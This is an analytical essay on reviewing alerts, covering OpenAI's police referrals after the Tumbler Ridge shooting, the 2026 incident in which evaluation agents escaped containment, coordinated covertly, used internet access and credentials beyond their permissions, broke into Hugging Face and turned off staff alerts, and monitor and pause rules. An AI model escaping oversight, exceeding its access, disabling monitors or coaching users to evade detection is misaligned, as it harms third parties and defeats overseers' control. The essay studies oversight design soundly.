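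A company has reason to look for a real place, a weapon the user owns and a date, because someone who is only angry, or writing a thriller, will seldom mention all three. But someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot all three either. They may ask only about the weapon, because that is what they need help with, and they may not have chosen a date.

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose that 10,000 flagged accounts include 10 whose owners will attack someone. Of these attackers, 60% mention a target, 70% a means and 30% a time. Of the harmless users, 20% mention a target, 30% a means and 5% a time. If the three details occur independently of each other, the results are:

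| Details needed for a referral | Attackers referred, out of 10 | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.3 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Any two | 5.6 | 789 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 9.2 | 4,675 | 0.2% |

A company that requires all three details misses nearly nine attackers in ten. Accepting any two would catch about four more of them, but would also refer about 760 more harmless people. Changing the number of details required only trades one kind of error for the other. To tell the two groups apart more accurately, reviewers have to weigh what the details mean, such as by treating a photograph of the user's own gun as stronger evidence than a question about guns in a film. The experts OpenAI has brought in might help with this, but the company has published no evidence of how much.

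The Tumbler Ridge conversations show another weakness. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned the shooter's first account for discussing an attack on a "famous real-world mall", according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, she had named a target, but not the one she later attacked. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers have told the court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. A reviewer therefore could not have warned the school, but could have told the police about her.

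Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT advised the user, on her second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction and leave out real locations. If that is right, the lack of a target in her later messages was not evidence that the risk was low. A test that counts explicit details works worst on a user who has already been banned once and knows that someone is looking for those details.

### How soon is imminent?

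OpenAI has relaxed its evidence requirements for reviewers, but its April 2026 description of the policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk".

The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the alert, so even a reviewer who was certain in June that Van Rootselaar would eventually shoot someone might have concluded that the danger was not imminent. Requiring imminent danger makes sense for an emergency call-taker, because officers can respond only to what is happening now and a witness can call again if things get worse. But an AI company that bans a user stops seeing that person's conversations unless it recognises their next account, so a decision not to refer can easily become final.

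Leaving the account open would let reviewers see whether the danger grew, but the company would then be providing its chatbot to someone it suspected of planning violence. Referring credible threats to the police even when they are not imminent would avoid this problem. The police would have to accept reports that warrant a conversation or a records check, not an armed response, and the company would have to make that distinction clear in the referral. This rule would also put many more harmless people's names in police files.

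### The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. This shows that the company considers its earlier decision wrong by its current standards, but it is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. OpenAI made the statement knowing how the case had ended, and a rule that referred every user who mentioned a gun would also have referred the account.

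OpenAI has not published how many harmless users the new criteria would also have picked out. Without that number, nobody can say whether the referrals would pass the cost-based threshold.

The benefit of a correct referral is uncertain too. Suppose police prevent the attack in half of the cases where the referral is correct. With 999 harmless users referred for each attacker, they would investigate about 2,000 harmless people for every attack they prevented. In Tumbler Ridge, police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Learning that someone there had been describing shootings might have changed how officers saw the household, or it might have led only to another visit with no further action.

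OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having reviewers apply the new criteria to every account it banned for violence in June 2025. The reviewers should not know what any of the users did afterwards, so OpenAI would have to remove details that identify the famous case. If it then published the number of accounts they would refer, even without names or quotations, the public would learn far more than it did from the company's statement about a single account.

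OpenAI had an earlier reason to look at those accounts again. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably preceded the shooting. She does not mention anyone re-examining accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. If the new criteria were ready in time, a second look could, by the company's own reasoning, have led to a referral before the shooting. Any organisation that lowers its escalation threshold has to decide whether to review the alerts it dismissed earlier, and the most serious of them deserve another reading.

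### The case against reporting more users

Michael Geist, who writes on Canadian technology law, raised the main objection soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot produces and regulating what a company does about its users' words. The first kind of law can forbid dangerous instructions, but the second makes companies watch private conversations more closely, because they would be liable for anything they failed to report.

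Geist also doubts that such a duty would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies also handle text messages, emails and stored files, and a threat in an email is no less serious than one typed into ChatGPT. If the same standard applied to all of these, it would cover almost everything people write. He warns that a low standard could expose users to "police investigations or worse".

Mistaken reports can do serious harm. As in swatting, they may send armed officers who expect violence to someone's house, and a report from a large company may seem more reliable than an anonymous phone call. A flag on an account also doesn't prove who typed the words. Someone with access to a victim's account could write threats there, hoping the company would call the police, so a reviewer has to ask who was using the account as well as what they meant.

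More reporting could also make dangerous people harder to find. Some users with violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. If they expect the company to report them, they may stop confiding, and then neither the company nor anyone it might have directed them to can help. Others can switch to AI models run on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, warned the Southport Inquiry about such models, according to Head Topics.

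Police capacity is another limit. A YouTube executive told the same inquiry that British authorities would be overwhelmed if the platform reported all the hate speech it removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). This is a good argument against reporting everything, which few people propose. A company that has already narrowed its alerts to the cases a dozen employees stop to discuss has far fewer to consider reporting.

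Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the user would have done more good than banning them, as OpenAI did, but he thinks the company "should be judged based on its processes" and on whether it followed them. He would require companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. If the rules turned out to be too strict, the government could develop a common standard.

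Disclosure answers the complaint that nobody can inspect a company's private threshold for reporting users. It does less for people whom a user is threatening now, since a company could publish a poor rule and follow it faithfully. A yearly total of referrals wouldn't reveal the company's mistakes either, because it would count dangerous and harmless users together and leave out everyone the company flagged but didn't report. But a government that fixed a threshold today would be guessing, because it doesn't know how many users any given threshold would affect. It is therefore sensible to start with disclosure and set common rules later, as Geist suggests, provided that companies disclose enough to show how often they are wrong.

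### Alerts about pupils' writing

Schools have more experience of this kind of monitoring. Some American districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. AP reported in 2025 that one such product, Gaggle, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. Staff judged almost two-thirds of them harmless, including over 200 from homework.

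Staff judged roughly one alert in three useful, a far higher share than in the computer security examples. The figure doesn't apply to an AI company looking for future killers. The software in Lawrence looked for several kinds of trouble, most of them much more common than planned murder, and staff counted an alert as useful if it raised a real concern, whether or not harm would have followed. The number of pupils in trouble whom the software missed is also unknown.

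A school can settle most of its alerts easily. A teacher who knows the pupil can recognise that a flagged text is a short story, and a counsellor can talk to the pupil the same day. An AI company has no such person to ask, so the first person to meet the user may be a police officer. Even if the company had the same share of false alarms as a school, each one would do more harm.

Schools can lose this advantage by bringing in the police too soon. AP also reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl, who spent a night in jail, after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates. The software had correctly detected violent words, but the adults treated the joke as a plan to commit violence.

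OpenAI has begun to build some alternatives to notifying the police. It may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the system and a reviewer find signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Relatives can tell the company things it doesn't know about the user, but they are the wrong people to notify when they may be the targets, as Van Rootselaar's mother and half-brother were.

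### What the referral figures leave out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether any increase came from looser criteria, better detection or a larger number of violent users.

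OpenAI claimed that the referrals were "disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports in support. In one case, a Brazilian farmer had allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

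The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for words he would never have acted on. The lawyer's complaint matters in either case, because an investigator who sees only one side of a conversation can't tell whether the user brought up killing or was continuing a story the chatbot had started. A company that refers a user to the police should send enough of the conversation for them to judge it.

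OpenAI publishes more informative figures about government requests. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* states that the company received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Equivalent figures for referrals would show how many accounts staff considered reporting and how many they reported. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to any particular measures.

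OpenAI reports child exploitation far more often than violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. That doesn't show that OpenAI could report violent users as freely, because an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation is usually evidence only that a crime might follow.

### The lawsuits and Canada's bill

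By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia had filed them in a federal court in California. Altman had publicly apologised in April for the failure to alert the police, but the company asked the judge to dismiss all the cases.

A central question is whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff relies on the duty of California psychotherapists to protect third parties. OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

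The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI, unlike most businesses, employed people to assess threats and that those people had read the messages. But if a company were liable only for what its reviewers had read, it could protect itself by reviewing less. Making it liable for threats it failed to look for would force it to watch everyone more closely, as Geist fears. A court that recognises a duty will have to choose between these incentives or find a way to limit both.

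The public may soon be able to compare some of the conversations with the test OpenAI applied. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request to keep them sealed. She ordered the parties to file versions of the complaints on 8 December that were largely uncensored but omitted instructions for making weapons. The parties still had to propose which parts of the complete chat records to withhold.

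Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, and it was still before Parliament in late September. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful output and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). They would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, according to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026). Neither source lists a duty to report users to the police, although British Columbia's premier had called for national rules on when AI companies must do so. If Parliament passes the bill in that form, OpenAI will still choose its own threshold for reporting users to the police, but a regulator will be able to ask for the evidence behind it.

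## Deciding whether to stop an AI system after an alert

A company that reports a user to the police leaves the next step to officers who may know more about that person. When an alert concerns one of the company's own AI systems, its staff can stop the system themselves. A mistaken stop wastes time and computing power, but it doesn't lead the police to visit anyone.

OpenAI's staff had to decide several times in the summer of 2026 whether to stop an AI system. They were testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, on finding weaknesses in software. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI employees had noticed agents breaking rules more than six weeks before the break-in, and had investigated an alert about it two weeks before.

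### What staff saw and what they decided

OpenAI described the warning signs in a technical report on 26 August. Most of them involved Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The activity continued |
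| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed the night before under heavy use by agents. Responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
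| 7 July | The weaknesses that staff knew about were closed | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

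### A genuine alert and no rule for it

On 27 June, the responders did well at the part of the job that reviewers usually find hard. They established that the alert was genuine, traced it to the right evaluation and worked out that the agents were communicating. The on-call staff then misjudged what these facts required and advised letting the run continue.

OpenAI's account doesn't explain the advice. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about scanning could look like the test working as intended, which security analysts would call a benign trigger. The staff needed a rule about boundaries to distinguish permitted hacking from prohibited hacking, for example that a run must stop if its agents contact each other or reach systems outside their task. The agents in this evaluation were supposed to work separately, so they had already broken such a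 boundary.

Stopping would also have caused fairly little disruption, since staff can usually run an evaluation again. Pausing a test is easy to reverse, as starting the bombers' engines was in 1980, so staff can do it on weaker evidence.

One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders who investigated on 27 June also knew about it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Those leaders saw a failed service and a compromised administrator account, which looks like an ordinary break-in, and they treated it as one. Staff had a rebuilt service online within five and a half hours of opening the incident.

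That repair closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for others. They were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Someone who knew what had happened in May, June and July would have seen agents in separate runs doing the same forbidden things for six weeks, which is much stronger evidence of a problem with the models than any single alert. A shared record of past alerts, searchable by the name of the affected system, might have been enough to reveal this pattern.

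The decision to restart was therefore at least as important as the one on 27 June. Restarting a system is a way of dismissing the alert that stopped it, so it needs the same evidence as any other dismissal.

### How much of this is hindsight

The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ on how much blame the staff deserve. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post it writes that they "should have".

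There is a case for the milder wording. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report, based on four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures, that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. An unnamed employee told *Time* that models had escaped their test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. If those escapes ended harmlessly, the responders had some reason to expect the next one to as well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff correctly let pass that month, so we can't calculate how often a stricter rule would have stopped harmless runs.

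Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in later runs. To prevent it, staff would probably have had to suspend all the hacking evaluations until they understood why agents kept leaving their tasks. Acting in late May could have done more to help. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available.

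But the May decision can be judged without knowing what the agents did later. Their internet access was against the rules on the day the team saw it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had also already recommended emergency protocols for AI systems that escape human oversight, a year before the break-in.

OpenAI plans changes to help staff who recognise a problem know what to do about it. The company is writing a set of severity levels, each with a required response. The behaviours that will trigger escalation include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. What staff saw in late May and on 27 June would have met both descriptions. The plan also specifies which teams must take part in a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system, arrange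 for affected outsiders to be told, or approve a restart. These "decision rights" matter because an engineer on call at the weekend (27 June was a Saturday) may hesitate to halt a colleague's expensive experiment without clear authority.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI announced a more specific rule before it published the technical report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how an alert now reaches a person:

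1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.
2. If something looks wrong, the detectors pass the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the activity is probably a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
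4. If those teams cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule applies to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and to evaluations, when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, the monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

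The main change is that uncertainty leads to a pause under the new rule. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought there was a strong enough reason to stop it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures "call for" an immediate pause, whereas OpenAI writes that teams are "expected" to pause, which leaves some room for a team that disagrees.

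The two 30-minute periods add up, so agents could keep working for an hour after the system first detects them, or longer if nobody answers the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to terminate an evaluation automatically when a page goes unanswered. Paging three teams at once makes an answer more likely, but each team may assume that another is handling it, so one named person should be responsible for the pause.

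Whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on how "highest priority" and "false positive" are defined. The rule applies only to alerts with the highest priority, which software assigns before any person looks. The June alert came from a network security tool, not from a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, and scanning alone might have received a lower priority. The responders could also have called the alert a "false positive" because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The rule works only if staff agree, before an alert arrives, that "false" means the agents stayed within their task.

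Staff must also be able to tell what to pause. On 19 July, they first had to trace the alert to ExploitGym. If they had paused the evaluation at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, they would have acted about two hours before 14:43, when OpenAI's chronology lists agents reading 956 of its stored passwords and keys. But without knowing the source of the activity by 12:33, they could only have paused a whole class of runs. OpenAI is developing a tool that would make this possible by halting evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

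### What the rule costs in needless pauses

Suppose the system sends staff 100 pages, of which 5 are genuine. Staff show in time that 70 of the 95 false pages are false, and they pause the activity for the other 30 pages. Of those 30 pauses, 5 are needed and 25 are needless. The table compares this with three other outcomes. In the "hurried" row, staff clear 90 of the false pages but also 2 of the genuine ones. In the last row, the default is reversed, so staff pause only if they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is genuine, which they manage for 2 of the 5. All the numbers are invented. As before, a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false escalation, which here means a needless pause.

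| | Needless pauses | Needed pauses | Genuine pages without a pause | Share of pauses needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on every page | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 95 |
| 30-minute rule, careful staff | 25 | 5 | 0 | 17% | 25 |
| 30-minute rule, hurried staff | 5 | 3 | 2 | 38% | 203 |
| Pause only if proved genuine | 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 297 |

From the second row down, the share of pauses that were needed rises while the results get worse. A manager who judged the teams by that share would rank the hurried staff above the careful ones, and would rank the default highest, even though it lets three genuine cases continue.

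The careful and hurried staff do equal harm if a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless pause, but a miss is probably worse than that. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as long as 112 three-hour pauses. The incident may not explain the whole pause, since OpenAI also suspected that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, but the comparison leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

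At a ratio of 99, one mistaken clearance in 100 pages does more harm than the 70 correct clearances prevent. The staff in this example would do better than pausing on every page only if they paused for more than about 86% of the genuine ones. That is around the level claimed for experienced security analysts and above the average of the volunteers who judged login alerts. The rule that staff should pause when unsure makes this target easier to reach, but people who feel sure too quickly can easily miss it.

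Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, warns that an organisation that can't see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. OpenAI had to do something similar in July, when it halted its most advanced models across its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. Better records of which agent did what would allow smaller pauses, which staff would have less reason to avoid.

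### The pressure to clear an alert

The deadline favours safety only if staff use the half-hour to find out what happened. But the research team, which is also paged, may lose hours of work if the run stops, so it has a reason to look for an innocent explanation and accept the first one it finds. An engineer who has paused five runs over false alarms in a month may also be reluctant to pause a sixth.

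The easiest place to find an innocent explanation is the model's own reasoning. An agent may write that it is only testing a connection, and a reviewer with ten minutes left may believe it. Fortune reports that, according to research at Anthropic and elsewhere, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. Even if that training works well, the reasoning is not independent evidence, because the monitor has already read it. A network log that shows no connection to an outside address is better evidence, provided the agent could not alter the log.

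A company can reduce the pressure by making it easier to pause a run than to clear an alert. Any one of the paged staff could order a pause without giving a reason, while clearing an alert would require a named piece of independent evidence and the agreement of someone outside the research team. If the run can continue later from a saved copy, a mistaken pause is also less disruptive. The company should also re-examine cleared alerts.

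### Pausing first and asking afterwards

OpenAI already uses a different default for some of its own staff. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works by itself for long periods. OpenAI had suspended internal use of the model after it took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with the monitor in place. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to evade a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and may let it continue.

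An agent that the monitor catches this way can do no further harm while someone investigates, even if nobody answers for hours. Of the 100 pages in the example, all 95 false ones would interrupt work, but 70 of the interruptions would last less than half an hour. These interruptions may be a minor problem for an office task but a serious one for a training run that uses thousands of chips. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less.

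The weak point in stopping a system after an alert is the person who decides whether to resume it. A user who gave the model a task wants the result, and has an even stronger motive than a research team to believe that the monitor was wrong. For a severe alert, someone other than that user should approve the restart.

OpenAI tested this monitor by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and the company judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. "Low severity" is a fair description of the result, but it seems too low a grade for the action the model attempted. A company that grades alerts by results will tend to dismiss alerts about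 actions that failed by luck.

### How quickly the new system has worked

OpenAI's published figures on its expanded monitoring all come from its own measurements. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from July with the new safeguards in place. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then taken 30 minutes to respond, a pause would have come about an hour after the escape.

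This result is encouraging about the detector, but the test was easy. OpenAI writes that, in reviewing past runs, it had specifically improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A monitor improved in this way should do well on the same incident and may do worse on a new one. The result also comes without a count of false alarms over the same period, which matters because a monitor that paged staff every hour would also have caught the escape.

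The replay could not test the decision that went wrong. Thirty hours is ample time for a person to act, but on 27 June the staff had two weeks. The new alert would have helped only if they had treated it differently from the old one. The new rule gives a reason to think they would have, but the earlier warning does not. A live drill would better test whether staff would respond differently.

In September, a model reached the live internet without permission during a training run. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, while the run was still under way. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The two delays are not directly comparable, because the September figure covers only the time until review began. A comparison would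 need the time at which the September run stopped.

A rule about the first 30 minutes after a page applies only once someone has been paged. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Such a rule could not have helped during that time. He also writes that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had been responsible for a breach in May. The article promotes the kind of monitoring that security companies sell, and it gives too little detail to establish what caused the delays.

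### The American government's recommended practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in an earlier NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond.

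The practices go further than OpenAI's rule. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend that companies shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. OpenAI calls fully automatic shutdown its "end goal" for severe problems, but for now it relies on people to decide. Automatic shutdown removes the pressure to clear an alert in time, but it also turns every false alarm into a pause, as in the first row of the table. It therefore makes most sense where the detector is rarely wrong or a miss would be very harmful.

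The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not meet this definition but carried a foreseeable risk of doing so. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May would probably have counted as an incident, depending on how one reads "significant", and at least as a near-miss. Naming near-misses gives staff a reason to record and report failed escape attempts.

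If an attacker has tricked an agent into misbehaving, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so they do not class the event as primarily a control incident. The *TechRadar* article criticises this as a blind spot. The distinction should make no difference to the person on call, who has to stop an agent that is inside someone else's systems regardless of who sent it there. Staff can work out the cause afterwards.

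The same article objects that the agencies' list of layers to monitor leaves out identity records, which show who used which account or key. OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support, since unusual identity-related activity set off the 19 July alert. The system that the agent enters creates these records, so they can give a reviewer the independent evidence they need.

OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had turned off alerts meant for staff (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA list monitor outages and tampering among the events for which a company should have a shutdown policy (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Under such a policy, a reviewer would treat a silent monitor as "no reading" instead of "all clear".

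The recommendations on restarting are the most relevant to what happened in July. Before agents run again, staff should rebuild the environment from verified versions, confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also record the decision and the remaining risk. On 7 July, OpenAI's staff had rebuilt Artifactory and closed the weaknesses they knew of, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. If staff had been required to show that those monitors would have caught the earlier activity, the evaluations would have stayed off until someone connected the monitors.

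Under the practices, senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. That helps only if they hear about the earlier alerts. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, so they could have been sincerely satisfied with a risk that two groups of their staff had reason to rate much higher.

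## Testing whether the review works

An organisation can't work out its reviewers' hit rate from ordinary records, because staff rarely follow up the alerts they dismiss. In the example of the million sessions, an average day's records show 901 dismissed alerts and 108 escalated ones, of which investigators find seven or eight to be genuine. These records could come from a reviewer who catches 85% of 9 genuine alerts or from one who catches half of 15. The records give a good estimate of the false-escalation rate, because nearly all the dismissed alerts are false in either case. To measure the hit rate, the organisation needs alerts that it knows are genuine, whatever the reviewer decides.

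### Test images in baggage screening

An organisation can create such cases by seeding, which means placing test alerts with known answers among the real ones. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to at least 1964, when Broadbent discussed it for people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

Airports test their screeners on a large scale with software called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If the screener doesn't react in time, the system reports the miss in a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

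In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. The average hit rate rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners got better at finding weapons, or perhaps because they came to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of each object, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. An average screener saw 345 test images every six months, so screeners saw the same objects repeatedly. The study had no comparison group working without test images, so it can't show whether the testing improved detection.

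The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found the item in 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores can therefore show who is performing better. But screeners found a larger share of the test images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

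The scores also leave out false escalations. The airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke minor rules, such as the limit on liquids. An organisation that seeds genuine alerts should therefore seed some known false alarms too.

Missing results can also distort the scores. GAO (2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees screening at American airports, make sure airports submit complete test-image results, as its rules already required.

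### How many seeded alerts are enough

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of genuine alerts, the probability of catching all *n* seeded ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When a reviewer catches all *n*, the 95% upper confidence limit on *m* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Seeded genuine alerts | Missed | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
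| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

If ten reviewers split 60 seeded alerts evenly and miss none, the result is good evidence about the team but very weak evidence about any one reviewer, who has seen only six.

Ranking individual screeners reliably can take hundreds of test images. Buser and colleagues split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, a screener had to see 125 test images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 images, and 0.9 took 481.

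The number of images needed for a reliable measurement grew as the average score approached its ceiling and the screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

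Screeners can recognise some test images as tests. According to research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one international airport judged that about a third of the images contained visible flaws and looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied the effect of such flaws with security officers in a simulated screening task. If screeners recognised a third of the tests and caught all of those, a score of 90% would mean that they caught 85% of the rest.

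Seeded computer alerts can have similar flaws, such as an account with no history or a login at exactly nine o'clock. Copying details from past attacks makes them more realistic, but the known attacks are the ones somebody caught, so they may be easier to detect than average.

Even perfectly realistic tests change the reviewer's expectations. In the million-session example, adding 30 genuine-looking test alerts a day, close to the 2.9% rate at the European airport, would raise the apparent share of genuine alerts from 0.9% to 3.8%. A reviewer who accepted that share as real and followed the cost rule would relax the cut-off by about 0.6 standard deviations. That reviewer would be almost as lenient as the one described earlier, who escalates 250 false alarms a day instead of 100. The organisation would measure a hit rate of 95% and might attribute it to its training, although the reviewer's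 ability had not changed.

Some extra leniency may be welcome, since people tend to miss rare targets, but the organisation should choose it deliberately. Three seeded alerts a day would raise the apparent share to only 1.2%, and the team would still judge 300 seeded alerts in 100 days.

It is also hard to decide when to reveal a test. Quick feedback helps people learn, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test image. For security alerts, someone can intercept an escalated test before anyone locks an account or calls the police, and the reviewer can find out at the end of the shift which tests they missed.

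### A second look at dismissed alerts

Seeded alerts test only for threats that somebody thought of. Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts can turn up others, but the sample must be large. If a sample of 300 includes no genuine case, up to about 1% of all dismissed alerts could still be genuine.

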